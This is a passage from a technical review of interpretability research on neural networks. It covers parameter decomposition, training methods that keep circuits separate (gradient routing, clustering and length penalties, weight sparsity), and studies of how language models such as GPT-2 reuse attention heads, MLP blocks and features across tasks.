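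Random scaling can miss errors that cancel. Suppose that 100 of the pieces with importance 0 each raise an output by 1% and another 100 each lower it by 1%. Scaling all of them at random typically changes the output by about 4%, but switching on only the first hundred doubles the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added scalings that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible, though it can only reduce the pieces that the decomposition has marked as unimportant.

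The adversarial version also penalises pieces for being important on many inputs. Rank-one pieces can otherwise merge. If task B in the two-neuron example wrote to the same direction as task A, the sum would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which also has rank one. A single piece could serve both tasks, and the importance penalty would be the same as for two. The new term is

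$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_x |g_c(x)|^p \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{x'} |g_c(x')|^p\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. For 50 inputs from each task, the merged piece costs $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7, and the two separate pieces cost $\log_2 51$, or about 5.7. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

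The full objective has five terms: the output difference under adversarial scaling, the output difference under random scaling, the importance penalty, the frequency penalty, and a penalty on whatever the pieces leave out of the original weights. Applying it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters gave about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position.

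This model has no known correct decomposition, so the researchers measured how well the pieces predict text. The last column of the table shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
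| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The pieces that the decomposition marks as important recover most of the model's behaviour, but leave out much of what it learned late in training. The decomposition also withstands only weak adversaries. An adversary choosing how to remove the unimportant pieces could push the output to a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original after 20 optimisation steps, and to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable, but the 160-step result contradicts the claim that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination.

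Several heads in the model's second attention layer attend to recent tokens. Much of this behaviour comes from the interaction between a single query piece and a single key piece, both spread across the heads. Removing that interaction eliminated the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong. This suggests that heads may not be the right units here, since ablating them one at a time would have made one mechanism look like several.

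### Decomposing only selected inputs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and comparing two tasks requires only the parts those tasks use. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, about a basketball player and a golfer. With so little data, nothing constrains what the parts do on other inputs.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) fixed this by training on two streams of data. On the target inputs, a small set of rank-one pieces must reproduce the output. On ordinary text, there is also a catch-all part available, which contains everything in the weights that the pieces don't. An adversary scales down the catch-all part on target inputs so that the pieces can't rely on it there. The importance penalty applies to both streams, which discourages the pieces from interfering with ordinary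 text.

In the toy model with 100 functions and 50 neurons, a decomposition targeting three functions recovered exactly three mechanisms in the MLP's input matrix. It took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

They then applied the method to the four-layer language model and two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". They decomposed the model once for each prompt and once for both together. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 18 matched pieces only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both. The remaining 8 had no strong match. The method can thus count shared and task-specific parts even when a part is smaller than a neuron or spread over several heads.

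Any count of shared parts may include parts that do general work. In a 12-layer model decomposed on the same prompts, some of the parts that mattered for both tasks also mattered often on unrelated text, such as parts active at the start of every line.

The researchers also extracted the pieces that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested.

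### Do mechanisms add up, and does the objective invent them?

The assumption that mechanisms add linearly in weight space means that each mechanism corresponds to a fixed part of the weights, which makes no difference on inputs that don't use that mechanism. Showing that the parts sum to the original weights is no evidence for this, because any matrix can be split into parts that sum to it. The adversarial tests suggest that the assumption is roughly true of the small language model, within limits.

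The assumption also gives little information about mechanisms that run together. If an input contains something for both tasks, the layer adds the results of $P_A$ and $P_B$ before the ReLU. The ReLU of a sum generally isn't the sum of the ReLUs, so knowing what each part does alone isn't enough to predict what they do together. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they have traced how strongly the pieces influence one another, but have not yet worked out the functions that connect them.

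Editing gives more independent evidence, because training doesn't optimise the parts for it. In the 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one to pandas. Within each pair, they swapped the directions the parts write to and adjusted their sizes. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, so this success wasn't picked from many attempts. The task is easy, though, because it consists of short memorised phrases.

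A training objective that rewards sparse parts may report them even when the network has none, and this is harder to rule out. It has already happened once, when the attribution-based method split the output matrix of the 50-neuron layer into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that all act together, effectively one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen $k$. They could produce a similar false split with their own method by making the importance penalty too strong, although the output errors then rose, which gave a warning. They also admit that they hadn't known which answer was right, so this part of the model did not test the method against a known mechanism.

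Other results suggest that the objective doesn't always impose sparsity. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix, which passes every input through unchanged, into the model with five features and two dimensions. The network needs the whole matrix on almost every input, and the decomposition correctly split it into two pieces, the fewest that can add up to it. In the language model, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the method had from half to four times the usual number available. The main decomposition has nearly 10,000 by a similar count, so the number may depend on other settings.

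Different random starts also give different pieces. In two full decompositions of the language model, the best-matching pieces had average cosines of 0.48 for the directions they write to and 0.51 for those they read from. Random directions in spaces of this size would give best matches of about 0.1, so the decompositions clearly have something in common, but they differ too much for any one list of pieces to be the definitive set of mechanisms. The targeted decompositions for numpy and pandas agreed much more closely across two starts.

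The frequency penalty can lead a decomposition to make a shared function look task-specific when the tasks represent their inputs differently. In the merged example, the matrix with rows $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ uses only the first input, and we could reasonably call it one mechanism that both tasks share. The penalty favours splitting it into two task-specific parts, and the split passes every ablation test because each part gives zero on the other task's inputs. Random scaling would reveal the split if the two tasks gave the layer inputs in the same direction.

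Like a learned mask, the method can keep one of two redundant routes and mark the other as removable. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that this problem may be worse in the targeted version, where the unused route can end up unnoticed in the catch-all part.

### What the method could show about arithmetic networks

A limited search found no parameter decomposition of a network trained jointly on arithmetic or list tasks. The mixed networks of Quirke and colleagues would be a natural place to start, since addition and subtraction share many of their nodes. A researcher could decompose one of these networks three times, once each for addition questions, subtraction questions and both, and match the pieces as Vigouroux and Sharkey did. If the MLP pieces for the two operations differed, they would be separate computations in the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues' network with identical hidden weights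 for two sums would be a useful control, because the method should find shared pieces in it.

Modular arithmetic would be less suitable for some questions. A network that adds with waves uses all its key frequencies on every input, so the importance penalty does not favour separating them, just as it did not favour splitting the identity matrix further. Xu's networks compute both sums and products on every input, so the pieces for both would always count as important. Scoring only one output head at a time would avoid this.

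Importance alone, like ablation, can't establish delegation, because the subtraction pieces would count as unimportant during addition in both a compute-all network and a select-first one. Bushnaq and colleagues also measure how strongly the current input drives each piece, regardless of any effect on the output. A subtraction piece with low importance but a strong response during addition would suggest that the network computes both answers and discards one.

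## Training a network so that its circuits stay apart

Researchers can change how a network is trained so that it learns different tasks in different parts, rather than trying to separate its circuits afterwards with masks or parameter decomposition. They have done this by restricting which weights an example can change, which neurons connect to each other, how long the connections are, and how many weights the network has. Only the first restriction requires knowing which task each example belongs to. With the others, any separation between tasks has to emerge without task labels.

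### Choosing which weights an example can change

Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these updates. The researcher gives each example a mask with a value of 1 for the parts it may train and 0 for the others. If a part's output is $a$ and its mask value is $m$, the network passes on

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

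where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals $a$, so the mask affects only what the network learns. Unlike a network with built-in experts, it still runs every part on every input.

A task can therefore depend on weights that training on that task never changed. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1 + w_2$. Both weights start at 1, and an input of 2 should give 10. If the mask blocks updates to $w_2$, training raises $w_1$ to 4 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The network then gives the correct answer, but removing $w_2$ would reduce it to 8.

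Cloud and colleagues had a similar difficulty with handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. They used digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 to train only the other 16. But a network that has learned to encode one group of digits can also encode the other quite well, so either half might encode both groups. They therefore penalised the total size of the 32 numbers.

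To check the split, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but gave almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The results hardly varied across 20 runs. This is stronger evidence of separation than ablation, because it shows that most of the information about 0 to 4 is missing from that half. A test for delegation needs the same kind of evidence about components that the task signal doesn't select.

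Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to reach two kinds of squares in a grid, with a module for each. Ablating one module steered the agent towards the other kind of square, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. In a language model, they restricted updates for the word "California" to one number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they hadn't routed those words, an effect they call absorption. Absorption helps when removing a whole subject using a few labelled examples, but it could be a problem for arithmetic. If a researcher routed only the addition examples, the part reserved for addition might absorb some of subtraction too.

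The masks add little computation, but the method requires labels, and the network loses some performance if the researcher later deletes a part of it. In one language model, Cloud and colleagues restored that performance with a very small amount of further training.

### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide a layer's inputs and outputs into clusters before training, usually four of equal size. They then measure how much of the weight matrix lies within clusters:

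$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

For two clusters of one neuron each, the matrix with rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ has $C = 18/20 = 0.9$. Training minimises the usual loss minus $\lambda C$, with $\lambda = 40$ in the main experiments. Because $C$ uses squares, one large connection between clusters lowers $C$ more than several small ones with the same total.

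A one-layer transformer trained this way solved modular addition completely, with no connections between clusters in any weight matrix. In an image classifier, the penalty also made circuits smaller. Without it, the circuits for the ten image classes each had 33% to 90% more parameters, 61% on average.

Smaller circuits did not mean more specialised clusters. In the image classifier, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class such as trucks, but clusters also specialised in the network trained without the penalty. A language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions showed hardly any specialisation with or without the penalty, and performed worse with it. An earlier version of the paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, reported that one or two clusters were enough for most inputs to a language model trained with the penalty. The revised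 version reports that a single cluster usually can't handle an input, whether or not the language model was trained with the penalty.

These results are less surprising given that $C$ depends only on the weights, so a network can have perfect clusters that each do a quarter of every task.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, show how weak the link between structure and function can be. Their network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, each of which receives an image of one digit. The modules need to exchange only one bit, about whether the digits are odd or even. Yet they were still only weakly specialised when they had about a tenth of the possible connections between them. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising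 one then usually revealed the other.

### Charging for the length of connections

The clustering penalty requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, instead place the neurons in a plane, one row per layer, and make long connections expensive. Apart from a similar charge on biases, their loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|, \qquad d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_* .$$

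Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the neurons' positions in their rows, and $y_*$ is the distance between rows. With $A = 0$, the penalty per unit of weight is the same for every connection, which encourages sparsity but not clusters. In the experiments on formulas, the penalty for a connection across the full width of the network is more than 20 times the penalty for a vertical one.

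Gradient descent can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons far apart, because moving the computation to neurons that are closer together would first make the predictions worse. Every 200 steps, the method therefore tries swapping important neurons, along with all their connections, with others in the same row. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, so the method can keep any swap that shortens the connections.

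Liu and colleagues tested the method on networks that compute several formulas at once. In the first test, the outputs were

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3 .$$

These formulas have no inputs in common, and the network split into two separate modules. In the second test, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. The network computed each square in one neuron and reused it for every output that needed it. So the length penalty separated the independent computations without preventing useful sharing.

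The penalty raised the prediction error from 0.0058 to 0.0074 for the independent formulas and from 0.000011 to 0.000085 for the shared squares. The second error grew nearly eightfold but was still tiny. Most of the experiments took only minutes on a laptop processor.

On addition modulo 59, the network formed three modules while accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy to between 15% and 34%. This drop fits better with the way transformers use waves to add, which relies on several frequencies together, than with Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting. Three reliable voters would still produce the right majority after losing one. All three modules serve the same task, so visible modules don't necessarily correspond to different tasks.

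Finding modules by eye also becomes impractical in larger networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the length penalty to reinforcement learning and adds methods for detecting the modules and working out what they do.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limit the number of connections instead of their length. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they keep falls gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

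The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, the researchers used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that achieved an average loss of 0.15. This loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

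The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel rather than a whole attention head, and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This method should fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. The researchers predicted this new error from the circuit, which is better evidence for the circuit than a high score on the task used to find it.

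The 16-fold difference is in the size of the circuits, not how much they overlap. Small circuits are less likely to overlap by chance, but two tasks could still use the same few nodes. Gao and colleagues report that some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks, especially in the more complex circuits, though much less than in ordinary models. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability.

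A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable function, far more than in ordinary models. But it warns that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on one task may be incomplete.

### When separation wastes capacity

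Separate circuits duplicate work when tasks share a subproblem. In the second test by Liu and colleagues, the shared network computes three squares. With a separate circuit for each output, it would compute six, because it would need $x_1^2$ three times, $x_2^2$ twice and $x_3^2$ once. Similarly, separate circuits for modular addition and subtraction would each compute the same products of sines and cosines.

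Separation also limits superposition. Golechha and colleagues point out that a layer divided into clusters can represent far fewer nearly perpendicular features than an undivided layer of the same size.

Keeping circuits apart may also stop training on one task from helping with another. In the parity experiments of Michaud and colleagues, networks learned a difficult combined task only when they also trained on the simple tasks it contained. Strict gradient routing would prevent the simple tasks from training the part of the network reserved for the combined one. Preserving an existing circuit can also lower accuracy, as happened when Quirke and colleagues kept restoring the inserted addition weights while their network learned subtraction.

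Limited capacity can lead to either separation or sharing. In one version of Béna and Goodman's experiment, both modules saw both digits, and they specialised when each became too small to recognise both. Csordás and colleagues found more sharing in networks that were too small for their tasks. The results are compatible, because small modules have to divide the work between them, while a small network with one pool of weights for all its tasks has to use the same weights for several of them.

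### What a separated network shows about an ordinary one

If a network keeps its accuracy after some of its parts are separated by task, the tasks don't have to share those parts. If accuracy falls, the tasks may need to share them, or training may have failed to find a good separate solution.

Separated networks can also help test methods for finding circuits. A researcher could train a network on addition and subtraction, route each operation to its own half of a layer, and check whether ablation or parameter decomposition recovers the split. The main experiments in these papers don't include such a network. Because routing doesn't guarantee separation, the researcher would first have to check what each half contains, as Cloud and colleagues did with their new decoder.

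These results don't show how an ordinary network is organised, because the penalty caused the networks to cluster fully. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks often divide into clusters more easily than networks with random weights. But when Golechha and colleagues looked for two clusters in an ordinary image classifier, only about 60% of the squared weight lay within them, compared with 50% for a random division.

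To connect their sparse models to ordinary ones more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal values into the other's at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

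These edits suggest that the ordinary model represents the same information as the sparse model, in a form the bridges can translate. They don't show that the two models process it with the same circuit, especially since the researchers trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one. Ordinary models of comparable ability also failed on long lists, which is further evidence of a similarity. But they could have failed for other reasons, so researchers would still have to find the averaging step inside them.

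## Which components language models reuse across tasks

A general language model learns arithmetic, grammar and trivia from the same text, without being given a list of tasks. So researchers who want to compare its circuits across tasks have to choose the tasks, write prompts for them, and decide which parts of the model to count. These choices strongly affect how much sharing they find.

### The first evidence of reuse

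Early circuit studies of language models examined one task at a time. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) pointed out that if every task had its own circuit, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They therefore compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads.

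One task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Matthew". In the other task, the prompt contains a worked example followed by a list of three coloured objects, and the model must give the colour of one of them.

In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the mover heads away from "Robert", so they copy "Matthew" into the output. The colour circuit also begins by detecting a repetition, in this case that the object in the question appears in the list. Content gatherer heads then pass the identity of that object to the mover heads, which copy its colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three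 colours would give.

The IOI and colour circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.78. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two. Of the seven unshared heads, the IOI circuit has three inhibition heads and one that lowers the score of the repeated name, and the colour circuit has three content gatherers.

The model always preferred the right name in the IOI task but answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were also active during the colour task, but spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When they adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the colour circuit work more like the IOI circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also responded as expected from the IOI circuit, which is better evidence of reuse than the accuracy gain, because directing the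 inhibition at the wrong colours gives away the answer. The inhibition and mover heads therefore seem to form a mechanism for choosing among options in the text, whether those are names or colours.

In 2024, Lan, Torr and Barez studied tasks that are more obviously related: continuing sequences of numbers, number words and months. According to Li and Subramani's summary, they found that these tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. This is plausible, since continuing either "two, three" or "February, March" requires the model to recognise an ordered list and find its next member.

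In both studies, the researchers chose tasks they expected to be similar. Merullo and colleagues did have an outside comparison, the known GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing a later year, which has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit. But they patched only attention heads, so we can't tell from the overlap they measured whether the tasks share MLP layers.

### Six tasks in five models

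Li and Subramani tested a more varied set of tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage
- easy multiple-choice science questions
- hard multiple-choice science questions

The researchers used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the model's parts with edge attribution patching, using averaged gradients, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that made the top 10% in at least half of the task's examples. They then repeated the search with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. They ran both methods twice, first on what they call blocks (attention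 heads and whole MLP layers) and then on single MLP neurons.

| Parts and scoring method | Reuse across examples | Extra damage from removal | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, attribution | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, attribution | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

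Reuse is the share of a typical example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Extra damage is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when the same number and type of random components are removed, as a share of its original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

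Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are stable across examples, and removing those found with attribution patching greatly reduces performance. But removing another task's circuit reduces performance about as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Replacing the removed values with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

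Finding the same components across examples is weak evidence on its own that they form a circuit that performs the task. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. The same components recurred across examples most often during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model could barely add.

### Why whole MLP blocks make circuits overlap

The low specificity of the larger circuits is less surprising given what they contain. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Its addition circuit contains about 29 heads and all 28 blocks, so removing that circuit removes every MLP in the model, and the model could perform few tasks without them. The other five circuits each contain roughly 16 to 21 of the MLP blocks.

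In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is only 24 components, and for most tasks nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85 however different the tasks are.

Circuits share attention heads much less than MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shares an average of 26 components with each of the other circuits. About 18 of these are MLP blocks, which are shared automatically because the addition circuit contains every MLP block. The remaining 8 or so are heads, out of 29 in the addition circuit and about 40 in the other. Chance would give about 2 shared heads, so the overlap is greater than chance, but it is only about 0.13 for heads, compared with 0.29 for all components.

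All six circuits in this model share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. If the same number of blocks had been chosen at random for each circuit, all six would share only about three blocks, so some blocks consistently score highly. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work, but they didn't examine what the blocks compute.

The three shared heads look general-purpose, judging by their attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. One puts 76% of its attention on the start-of-text marker, which is common in heads that have little information to retrieve. Another attends mainly to the body of the prompt, with 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the IOI task. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt.

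Addition's circuit was more specific to its task than the others were. Li and Subramani also tried a stricter definition, which counted a component only if it ranked in the top 10% in every example. Under this definition, removing the components exclusive to addition's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the components exclusive to any other task's circuit reduced accuracy on the remaining tasks about as much as on that task, or more. The cut-off also mattered, as the addition circuit was specific in most models when they kept only the top 1% of components.

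### What neurons reveal and what they miss

Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can share every block without sharing any neurons. Li and Subramani found something close to this, with near-zero overlap between the neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks. Only the easy and hard science questions overlapped substantially, at 0.35 to 0.56, which shows that the method can detect shared neurons when two tasks are nearly the same.

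However, removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They removed the 256 features that were important in at least half of the IOI examples, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed the most important features for each example separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it more than 100,000 times less likely.

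They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Requiring a part to matter in half of the examples therefore discards the most important step of this task. A lower threshold would keep more of that step but also admit more noise.

The altered prompts also affect the result. For addition, the researchers compared each sum with a different sum. Components that only detect that the prompt asks for a sum have the same value in both prompts, so they get no score and don't enter the circuit. For the three multiple-choice tasks, the altered prompt shuffles the answer options, which favours components that track the position of the correct option. With relevance patching, the colour questions share 46% to 86% of their circuit components with the science questions. This overlap probably reflects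 the multiple-choice format more than shared knowledge.

### Universal and specialised heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small without using altered prompts. The tasks included IOI, coloured objects, number comparison, subject-verb agreement and recalling which country a capital belongs to. For each task, they wrote five paraphrases of 100 examples and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. They averaged the gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording, then extracted the main directions of the averaged gradients in each layer.

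Their units are the model's 144 heads and 24 MLP weight matrices, two per layer. To count as shared, a unit must be important for both tasks, and the tasks' gradients must also point in similar directions within it. If a unit has $m$ main directions $a_i$ for one task and $n$ main directions $b_j$ for the other, all of length 1, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{\min(m,n)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_i \cdot b_j)^2 .$$

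The main directions for any one task are perpendicular to each other. The overlap between two tasks is 0 if their sets of directions are perpendicular, and 1 if one set lies entirely within the space spanned by the other. Two tasks can therefore depend heavily on the same head and still have an overlap of 0, which a count of shared heads wouldn't show.

Zhang and colleagues labelled nine heads as universal, all in the first three layers. They found few specialised units in the next four layers, and most of the heads that serve one task or one family of tasks were in the last five. To test these labels, they restricted the residual stream to the directions linked to a group of units. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the right answer relative to a wrong one. Columns that cover several tasks give the lowest and highest values.

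| Group of units | Number comparison | Subject-verb agreement | Pronouns | IOI | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 universal | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 1.82 to 4.51 | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| 2 for number comparison | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 for agreement | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.95 to 2.20 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 6 for IOI | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | −0.46 to −0.16 | 0.67 | −0.53 |

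The universal heads help on every task, and each specialised group helps on its own tasks. A specialised group can also affect other tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that the number-comparison heads have no significant effect on the other ten tasks, but their table shows that these heads lower the IOI score by 0.50, more than they raise either number-comparison score. They mark this effect as highly significant.

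The agreement units help even more with choosing "he" or "she" than with choosing between singular and plural verbs. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reuse. They found no separate circuit for pronouns and suggest that the model chooses them by combining parts that serve other tasks. If so, the label "agreement" reflects how the researchers grouped the tasks more than what the units compute.

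### How much the labels depend on thresholds

The number of units in each category depends heavily on the thresholds. One version of the method sets the cut-off for universal units at the 90th percentile of scores, so about 17 of the 168 units would pass in any network, even one whose tasks had almost nothing in common.

Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis uses fixed thresholds and only two task families. It labels 30 units universal, assigns 124 to one of the families, and finds no task-specific units, although the main analysis reports several. Lowering the universal cut-off by 20% changes the labels of 36 units. The researchers consider the classification robust because the other four thresholds have little effect and the division into families persists. These results support the division into families, but they don't establish how many units are universal.

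The universal heads also failed to replicate in a second model of similar size, Pythia-160M. There the method found them mostly in the ninth and tenth layers (numbered from 0 to 11), with none in the first five. As a group they had almost no significant effect, and a random group of 22 units raised the score more on both pronoun tasks. Some of the specialisation did carry over, with a single late head again serving the two tasks about countries, but number comparison involved five heads and an MLP matrix instead of two heads.

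### Why the studies disagree about the same heads

The three studies measure different things under the name of sharing.

| Study | Parts compared | Contrast between prompts | When two tasks share a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Heads | The repeated name, or the object in the question | It is among the top 2% of heads for both at some step |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Different numbers, names, logic or answer order | It is in the top 10% for at least half of the examples of each |
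| Zhang and colleagues | Heads and MLP matrices | None, only paraphrases | It matters for both, with similar gradient directions |

Merullo and colleagues describe the mover heads as one of the clearest cases of sharing between the indirect object identification (IOI) and coloured objects tasks. Zhang and colleagues, however, place two of GPT-2 Small's mover heads among their IOI-specific units, even though coloured objects is one of their 12 tasks.

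Both findings could be right. A head that copies "Matthew" in one task and "blue" in another performs the same function, but the gradients may point in different directions because the words have different vectors. Zhang and colleagues' measure would then separate two uses of one copying mechanism. The studies also used different models. Merullo and colleagues chose GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did badly on the coloured objects task, and a model that can barely do a task may not have a proper circuit for it.

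The two studies seem to agree that inhibition heads work against the coloured-objects task. Merullo and colleagues found a slight effect of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, the IOI-specific units, which include inhibition heads, lower the score on coloured objects by 0.53. This result is only weakly significant, but it fits the idea that inhibition heads are active in both tasks and useful only in IOI.

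### Addition and text that isn't a sum

Sun, Sun and Shepard reported that the attention heads that matter for addition in Gemma 2 2B change with the number of digits. The choice of which components to include in a circuit can hide this change. Li and Subramani's addition circuit for the same model contains no attention heads when they keep the top 10% of components, so it couldn't reveal the change. They also used only two-digit numbers. When they keep the top 20%, heads make up 40% of the circuit.

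In this model, an average of 41% of the features that matter for one sum belong to the addition circuit, compared with 4% for neurons. Removing the feature circuit reduces addition accuracy to zero, while removing another task's circuit lowers it by 26% to 31%. Addition therefore seems to have its own features, which recur from sum to sum. But none of the other five tasks involves arithmetic, so the model might also use these features for subtraction or multiplication.

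Features for addition can be active where there is no explicit sum. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature is active in some academic citations, where the model can work out the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year the journal began.

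The shared feature is stronger evidence of reuse than a shared block, because it has a narrow function that both texts require. An automated comparison could easily miss this reuse. Only 2% of random sums add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so a rule that keeps only parts that matter in at least half of the examples would discard the feature. If the list of tasks contained no citations, researchers would conclude that the feature served only explicit sums.

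### Real reuse or a failure to separate

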